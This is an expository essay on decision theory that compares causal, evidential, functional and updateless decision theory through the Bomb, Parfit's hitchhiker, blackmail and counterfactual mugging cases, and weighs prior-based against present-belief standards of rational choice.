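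They illustrate this with a blackmailer who has written a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse. Refusers then lose $900 on average, and payers lose $1,000. Followers of FDT who receive the blackmail letter therefore refuse to pay, even though they know that the prediction was wrong in their case. (If the error rate were above 0.1%, they would pay.) Even after receiving the letter, they don't want to switch temporarily to CDT, because according to FDT, people who would switch receive more such letters. Followers of CDT and EDT pay, and would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

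Demski argues that CDT, EDT and FDT are each the best theory by their own standard for judging acts. But if agents could choose which procedure to use in later problems, those following CDT or EDT would choose FDT in many of the cases at issue, whereas those following FDT would keep it. Demski concludes that someone reflecting on how to decide could not stably settle on CDT or EDT, but is less sure whether FDT is the only theory they could settle on.

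Some causal decision theorists accept that CDT recommends its own replacement and see nothing wrong with that. An objection to Gauthier that the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested to Parfit supports them. Gauthier had argued that the standard theory of rationality implies it would be better for us to believe his theory, and that his theory is therefore true. Kagan pointed out that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible, and if the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe don't matter. Similarly, CDT recommends switching to FDT as a useful change, like taking the drug in Schelling's Case, and this recommendation is not evidence that FDT is correct.

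Yudkowsky and Soares treat self-endorsement as a requirement on any theory that deserves to be called rational, so CDT's advice to abandon CDT shows only that CDT fails the requirement. Kagan's objection doesn't apply to this version of the argument, because it doesn't rely on CDT's authority in quite the same way, but the requirement then needs a separate defense. Parfit rejects the requirement. If someone rewards irrational people, being irrational will be beneficial, and he thinks a good theory of rationality should acknowledge this.

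The argument also supports less than it may seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT advises agents to switch for future dilemmas and to keep using CDT in any that are already under way. Switching to FDT today can influence forecasts that somebody makes tomorrow, but it can't influence one that a dead predictor made years ago. In Bomb, a causal decision theorist would approve of having switched only if the switch came before the simulation. Otherwise, CDT's chosen replacement would leave the $1,000 in future transparent problems and still take Right. (EDT may go further, because an agent who has not yet looked inside the boxes could treat a decision to switch as good evidence about an old forecast.)

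### The great commitment

The July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses MacAskill's remark that FDT is not playing the same game as CDT and EDT. It presents Schmied's "great commitment" as a way to reconcile the two sides. The commitment is to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

The idea seems much more attractive in the hitchhiker case than in the bomb case. In Schmied's version of the hitchhiker, the traveller reaches the cash machine and wishes they could leave without paying. They find that they can't, recognize that this is irrational, and realize that it is why they are alive. Schmied thinks people can change themselves in this way, just as someone who resolves at night to get up early may find themselves getting up when they don't feel like it. Schmied treats it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a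 resolution if it meant burning to death.

Schmied gives two reasons to prefer the great commitment to MacAskill's global CDT, which also allows for good dispositions that lead to irrational acts. First, the great commitment preserves the insight behind FDT as a single rule, whereas global CDT evaluates characters, rules, plans and so on separately. Second, we form dispositions in advance and can't foresee everything. Suppose that Omega, the predictor in Counterfactual Mugging, asks you for $100 after tossing a coin whose result was physically inevitable. Once you know the result, a disposition to pay can only lose you money, so no evaluation of dispositions that takes your knowledge into account will favour it. Someone who has made the great commitment still pays, because they do what they would have committed to before they knew the result.

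Unlike Gauthier's 1994 rule, the great commitment makes no exception for cases that turn out badly. But if Gauthier's rule applies to whole policies, it may not release Schmied's agent either. Suppose the traveller from the desert lives for another thirty years and then finds a bomb in Left. Without the great commitment, they would have died in the desert, so even if they burn to death now, they will have lived longer than they otherwise would have. By Gauthier's comparison, they should therefore take Left. Someone who had only made a particular promise to the driver, without adopting a general policy, should take Right. It is hard to believe that two people with the same past and prospects should choose differently because one of them once made a broader resolution. Parfit raised this problem with the example of the rescue party on the beach.

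It is also unclear exactly what the great commitment requires. Schmied calls it tautologically good, since it is a commitment to whatever it is good to be committed to, and leaves the details for later research. One reader asked whether they had just committed themselves to always demanding $9 in an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. That commitment would be good against people who give in, but two people who had both made it would get nothing when they played each other.

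The commenter Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". Schmied answered that one could instead speak of two facets of rationality, one concerned with choice and the other with commitment. Dai asked whether this division made sense apart from being easier to accept, and worried that a compromise adopted to win people over would cause more confusion later. Another commenter, on Schmied's own site, thought the compromise was correct. On this view, the rational algorithm to choose doesn't output the rational act, much as the best rules for a utilitarian to follow sometimes forbid the act with the best consequences. Schmied disagreed, siding with supporters of FDT and UDT, who hold that the seemingly irrational act is the correct one.

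## Whether present beliefs or prior beliefs set the standard

Supporters of FDT who think that taking Left in Bomb is the correct act need a standard that ranks it best. In comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski proposes that an agent should score each possible response by their prior beliefs, whatever they have since observed. Under the guaranteed payoffs principle, the agent instead scores each act by what they believe when they choose. If they are certain that Left holds a bomb, they give no weight to the possibility that it is empty.

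The two standards lead to different views of what a decision problem is. Suppose Left holds a bomb, Right costs $100, and nobody predicted the agent's choice. The agent knows the same things about the two boxes as the agent in Bomb, and followers of CDT and EDT treat the two situations as one problem. Demski says that for FDT they are radically different problems, because their priors differ. A follower of FDT takes Right if there was no predictor and Left if there was. Schwarz rejects this in a reply to a reader of *On Functional Decision Theory*, saying that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right.

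### A gambler who loses a good bet

Demski compares critics of FDT to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that the bet was foolish. The gambler now knows how the dice fell, but this doesn't affect whether the bet was good. People who would take Left on seeing a bomb are trillions of trillions of times more likely to save $100 than to burn, so on this view an agent who finds a bomb has lost a good bet.

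This is right about regret, since a sensible bet can lose. But the gambler chose before the roll and has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent in Bomb chooses after learning where the bomb is. The cases match only if the gambler also has a choice after the roll. Suppose a casino pays $30 if a die shows one to five and takes $100 if it shows six, so that the bet is worth $25 − $16.67 = $8.33 on average. The die shows six, and the croupier offers to return the $100. The gambler should obviously accept, however good the bet was.

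Gamblers who have lost would have a reason to refuse a refund only if something else depended on their willingness to lose the money. For instance, the croupier might be an excellent predictor who lets people play only if they would refuse the refund. People who would accept it then never play, while people who would refuse it gain $8.33 on average. This case has the same structure as Vaniver's coin bet. The two sides disagree about whether to accept the refund after a six in this case, and an ordinary gambler's losses can't settle that disagreement.

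A functional decision theorist might answer that the agent in Bomb did place a bet, when the predictor simulated the agent's decision procedure. But the person looking at the bomb never agreed to any bet. The agent in Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* is closer to the gambler, because this agent made a commitment in advance and reflects that bad luck doesn't release them from it. Someone who has made no commitment can say only that they would have accepted the bet if anyone had offered it.

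### The sandwich objection

MacAskill has a different objection to using the prior. In his example, you are choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. Your prior was that you prefer avocado, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by the prior, yet you should obviously choose hummus.

Demski replies that the prior should be used to compare policies, and a policy can already take account of what you learn. Suppose that before tasting anything you thought it 70% likely that you would prefer avocado. The sandwich you like better is worth 10 to you and the other is worth 4. Tasting them will tell you which is which, so there are four policies:

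| Policy | You prefer avocado (70%) | You prefer hummus (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take avocado | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Always take hummus | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Take the one you prefer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the other one | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Judged by your prior beliefs, the best policy is to take whichever option you prefer, so you should take hummus. MacAskill's objection works only against someone who uses the prior to compare the first two rows and ignores the other rows.

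The answer succeeds because your policy has no effect on what you find out. The chance that you will prefer hummus is 30% under all four policies. When you compare two responses to discovering that you prefer hummus, the 30% multiplies the value of each and cancels out, leaving 10 against 4. Someone who had updated on the taste would make the same comparison.

In Bomb, the probability of the observation doesn't cancel, because it depends on your policy. Your chance of seeing a bomb is one in a trillion trillion if your policy is to take Left on seeing one, and almost 1 if your policy is to take Right. Judged by your prior beliefs, the horrible outcome of taking Left therefore gets a tiny weight, and the $100 cost of taking Right gets a weight of almost 1. An agent who has updated on seeing the bomb gives both outcomes a weight of 1.

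A commenter on MacAskill's essay explains the difference in causal terms, using the example of someone designing an agent that will face one of these problems. Nobody is trying to predict the agent's choice of sandwich, so the design affects only what the agent does and what follows from that, and the designer should make the agent switch to hummus. In a problem with a predictor, the design also affects the prediction. The commenter suggests that FDT tells an agent to act the way CDT would tell a designer to make it act.

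The sandwich objection therefore fails. But you should take the hummus under both standards, so the case is no evidence for using the prior either. A defender of the guaranteed payoffs principle can explain the choice more simply, by saying that you now know you like hummus better.

### How agents get into a decision problem

Demski also objects that MacAskill describes Bomb from the point at which the agent has already seen the bomb. Demski holds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which Demski calls the problem's construction, and that we should judge agents by how well they do in the construction as a whole. In Bomb, the construction is to take an agent, simulate them, prepare the boxes with a tiny chance of error, and let the agent choose. If we did this with a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, we would expect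 one to burn. If we did it with the same number who would take Right, nearly all would lose $100.

Some decision problems cannot arise for every agent. If a blackmailer never makes mistakes and threatens only people who will pay, someone who would refuse never receives a threat. Demski thinks it can be a merit of a decision theory that following it makes a bad situation impossible. In 2019, a reader of Schwarz's post similarly argued that nearly all the situations in which FDT does worse than CDT are logically impossible if the predictors are perfect. Schwarz replied that the predictors were all meant to be fallible. The predictor in Bomb is also fallible, so an agent disposed to take Left can still end up looking at a bomb.

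Asking how a scenario could be constructed is a useful check on a thought experiment, and it would have exposed the ambiguity about what the simulated agent saw. But the same scenario can arise in more than one way. Suppose that in one game in a thousand, a prankster ignores the prediction, puts a bomb in Left, and copies the predictor's note. People who would take Left now burn to death in about one game in a thousand. Saving $100 justifies that risk only if they count death as a loss of less than about $100,000, so FDT now recommends Right to almost everyone.

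The agent still sees a bomb in Left and can still take Right for $100. On Demski's view, the choice should depend on how common pranksters are, because people who would take Left are now taking a much worse gamble. A critic will find it strange that an agent who can see the bomb needs to know how common pranksters are before deciding whether to set it off.

### The best strategy and the best next move

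Demski thinks one-player game trees make the prior-based standard precise without requiring an account of logical counterfactuals. The model comes from cousin_it's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014). Play starts at the root of a tree and ends at a payoff. Points that the player can't tell apart form an "information set", and the player has to follow the same rule at all of them. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree. If a predictor simulates the player, the tree includes the simulation's choice as another move by the player.

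A less gruesome version of Bomb is small enough to draw. A commenter on MacAskill's essay complained that the original exploits a bias, because most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, perhaps with a less accurate predictor. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the tree is:

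- The simulated player sees a fine in Left and takes **Left**.
  - 99%: Left is empty. The real player takes it and loses nothing.
  - 1%: Left holds the fine. The real player takes Left and loses $1,000, or takes Right and loses $100.
- The simulated player sees a fine in Left and takes **Right**.
  - 99%: Left holds the fine. The real player takes Left and loses $1,000, or takes Right and loses $100.
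  - 1%: Left is empty. The real player takes it and loses nothing.

If the player responds to the fine in the same way each time, taking Left costs 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 on average and taking Right costs 0.99 × $100 = $99, so the best strategy for the whole game is to take Left. But whenever the real player finds a fine, taking Left costs $1,000 and taking Right costs $100, so the best move from that point is to take Right. According to Demski, FDT recommends the best strategy for the whole game, while CDT recommends what results from requiring the best move from each point onward.

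A better strategy than either of these is for the simulated player to take Left and the real player to take Right if there is a fine. This costs 0.01 × $100 = $1 on average. Someone using UDT would choose it if they could, and would then obey the guaranteed payoffs principle. They can't choose it in cousin_it's model because the simulated and real players are in the same information set.

So the result depends on why these points belong together. If the player can't tell whether they are the simulation, grouping the points is natural, but then the player isn't certain what taking Left would bring and the principle doesn't apply. The game theorists' requirement doesn't strictly apply either, because it covers only parts of a game that start from a point the player can identify. If the player is certain that they are real, a critic will put the points in different information sets, while a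 functional decision theorist will keep them together because the same decision procedure receives the same input at both. That is a claim about subjunctive dependence, so the argument from the tree still needs that concept. cousin_it notes that some people are uneasy about giving a simulation its own move, because it raises confusing questions about what an observation is.

The two standards rarely disagree in more ordinary games. If the only player never forgets anything, the best strategy for the whole game also makes the best move at every point the player has some chance of reaching. Another post by cousin_it, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, describes ordinary expected utility maximization as UDT restricted to one-player games with perfect recall. The game with the fine doesn't meet this condition, since the real player doesn't remember the move they made as a simulation. *What is Wei Dai's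 Updateless Decision Theory?* limits the usual method further, saying that updating and then choosing the best act, taken literally, works only when a single player has a single opportunity to act.

The prior-based standard has a problem with observations that have prior probability zero under every policy. The response to such an observation makes no difference to expected utility, so every response is equally good by that standard. An agent who nevertheless makes the observation needs another rule. If they are certain what each act would bring, the guaranteed payoffs principle is the obvious choice.

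### What “more utility” could mean

MacAskill collects the passages where Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their paper that FDT gets more utility, and finds that the claim changes from one passage to the next. He objects that most versions of the claim don't favour FDT, and that the others need a defence the paper doesn't give.

| What the claim could mean | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| People who follow FDT get more utility over their lives | It depends on what the world is like |
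| FDT does better on average if an agent faces the same dilemma repeatedly | It depends on whether each repetition starts before or after the forecast |
| FDT gets more utility in expectation | The theories disagree about which expectation to use |
| FDT tends to get more utility in practice | It depends on which dilemmas people actually face |
| FDT does better in all “fair” dilemmas | Yudkowsky and Soares have no exact definition of fairness |
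| FDT does better across possible worlds, including ones the agent isn't in | CDT or EDT could also do well, depending on which worlds count |

MacAskill thinks the first reading is the most common. He shows how much it depends on information by asking which theory he would want his child to follow if a long-dead predictor had left boxes for her. He would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in them, but CDT if he knew and she didn't, because the contents could no longer change and she would get $1,000 more. One commenter disagreed and would want their child to follow FDT even in the second case, which means hoping that the child leaves $1,000 behind even when the parent can see that the box is full.

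Schwarz finds a similar ambiguity in the claim about fair dilemmas, whose outcome is supposed to depend only on the agent's behaviour in them. A causal decision theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since its outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. If "depends" means evidential dependence instead, EDT will often do better than FDT. The claim favours FDT only if we understand "depends" in FDT's sense.

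Demski accepts that the paper "dropped the ball" by not giving a setting in which fairness has an exact meaning. One-player game trees would provide one, because their payoffs depend only on the moves, so they cannot punish someone for following a particular theory. Demski interprets the claim that FDT does better as meaning that its followers take the acts UDT recommends, which have the highest expected utility by the prior. This claim is clear, and it is true in such games because UDT chooses whatever is best by the prior. It therefore gives no reason to use the prior.

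Bentham's Bulldog makes this objection in a more general form. Causal decision theorists can say that CDT gets the most utility causally, and evidential decision theorists can say that EDT gets the most evidentially, so each theory does best by its own measure. He adds that counting who ends up best off may favour EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people both more likely to smoke and less healthy. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, and he argues that its followers will be healthier on average. This is doubtful, because if people refrain from smoking because they follow EDT, there is no reason to expect fewer of them to have the lesion, and they would miss out on the pleasure of smoking.

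Dai gives a better example in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Most members of a population follow UDT or something similar, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell who follows which theory. They meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If 90% of the population follow UDT, they do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect, so they cooperate and average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Followers of CDT defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

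A commenter thought this no more troubling than the fact that it pays to be able to cheat when everyone else believes they can't. But Dai drew the more worrying conclusion that a CDT follower in this population has good reason not to become more like a UDT follower. This weakens Demski's argument that agents following CDT would choose to replace it. They would do so in many problems involving predictors, but not when they can benefit from other people's cooperation without being predictable themselves.

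### Begging the question

Each side accuses the other of assuming what it needs to prove. One commenter on MacAskill's essay says that the guaranteed payoffs principle assumes CDT is correct, and cites a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which the driver predicts perfectly and an agent who obeys the principle dies in the desert. Another commenter says that applying the principle amounts to little more than judging FDT by CDT's standards.

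This charge is too specific, since followers of EDT also obey the principle without using CDT's causal suppositions. They too refuse to pay the driver once they are home. Under both theories, agents first update on what they have seen and then compare acts.

Demski's version of the charge avoids this mistake. MacAskill's principle tells the agent to maximize utility, and Demski answers that the dispute is partly about what maximizes utility. A functional decision theorist can say that followers of CDT and EDT are the ones who fail in Bomb, because they don't maximize expected utility calculated from prior beliefs. So the principle does assume that an agent should set aside possibilities they know to be false, which FDT's supporters deny.

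MacAskill raises the corresponding objection to the argument from utility. Causal decision theorists think two-boxing gets more expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so it begs the question to tell them that FDT does better there. Demski makes the claim more precise by using the prior, but someone who thinks only present beliefs matter still has no reason to accept it.

Of the two assumptions, the one behind the guaranteed payoffs principle is easier to defend. Everyone agrees that burning to death is worse than losing $100, and that the agent knows which box leads to which. A defender of the principle needs only to add that these facts settle the choice. A functional decision theorist has to explain why agents should sacrifice themselves for outcomes they know won't happen. Vaniver concedes that this step needs justification and that the case for it hasn't been as compelling as it should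 be. The best support for FDT here is probably an example like the coin bet, where many people feel inclined to pay even though they know they have lost.

### Which prior should a real agent use?

A thought experiment comes with a prior, since its description specifies how accurate the predictor is and how the coin might have landed. Real people start life without a list of probabilities, and their opinions change constantly, so someone following UDT has to decide which of their past or imaginary states of mind to take the prior from.

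Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) examines how long an agent should keep the same prior. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for money, as in Counterfactual Mugging, and you pay. A week later Omega asks again, explaining that it is using the same toss. Your prior still gives each result a probability of one half, so by that prior you should pay again. If Omega asks for $100 every week for a year, you will pay $5,200 over a coin you knew from the start had landed the wrong way. The policy is harder to favor by the end of the year, but it is excellent by the prior, since you would have received $520,000 if the coin had landed the other way.

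Mathematical facts raise the same difficulty, for example if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. cousin_it thinks you should probably pay even if you could work out the digit by a long calculation, but admits that the game-tree model isn't detailed enough to show this. One of the tree's two branches would describe a world in which arithmetic is inconsistent. The prior also has to leave out the right facts. It seems natural to start from even odds that the millionth digit is odd, but if Omega used the first decimal digit, which is 1, hardly anyone would pay because they didn't know that digit as a child.

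There may be no single correct prior. In the discussion of his post, Dai remarked that it would be unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. A commenter defending a particular theory of learning agents replied that priors are subjective and that none is best in every universe, since agents tend to do well in the kinds of universe that are likely under their prior. The choice of prior matters in Bomb because two people who see the same bomb and agree about everything now in the boxes could be required to make opposite choices if they started with different views about pranksters.

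An agent's prior can also omit a relevant possibility because the agent has not conceived of it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility should revise the prior to include it, then use the revised prior to reconsider their plan. For example, an agent who intends to take Left in Bomb and only then thinks of pranksters should ask which policy would have been best if they had thought of pranksters from the start. If pranksters interfere in one game out of a thousand, the agent should take Right.

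A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. An author replied that the agent loses nothing by the relevant standard, because they do what would have been best by the prior they now believe they should have had. This reply is sensible if the agent can distinguish becoming aware of a possibility from learning that it is true. For example, thinking of pranksters changes the prior, but seeing a bomb in Left is not supposed to change it.

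The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. People often think of a possibility only after seeing it happen, and then have to guess how likely they should have thought it beforehand. Someone who has just found a bomb may well conclude that they should have expected bombs to be fairly common, and if they raise their estimate far enough, they will take Right. If they decide that they should have been certain of this bomb from the beginning, their revised prior is the same as their present belief, and they will do what the guaranteed payoffs principle requires.
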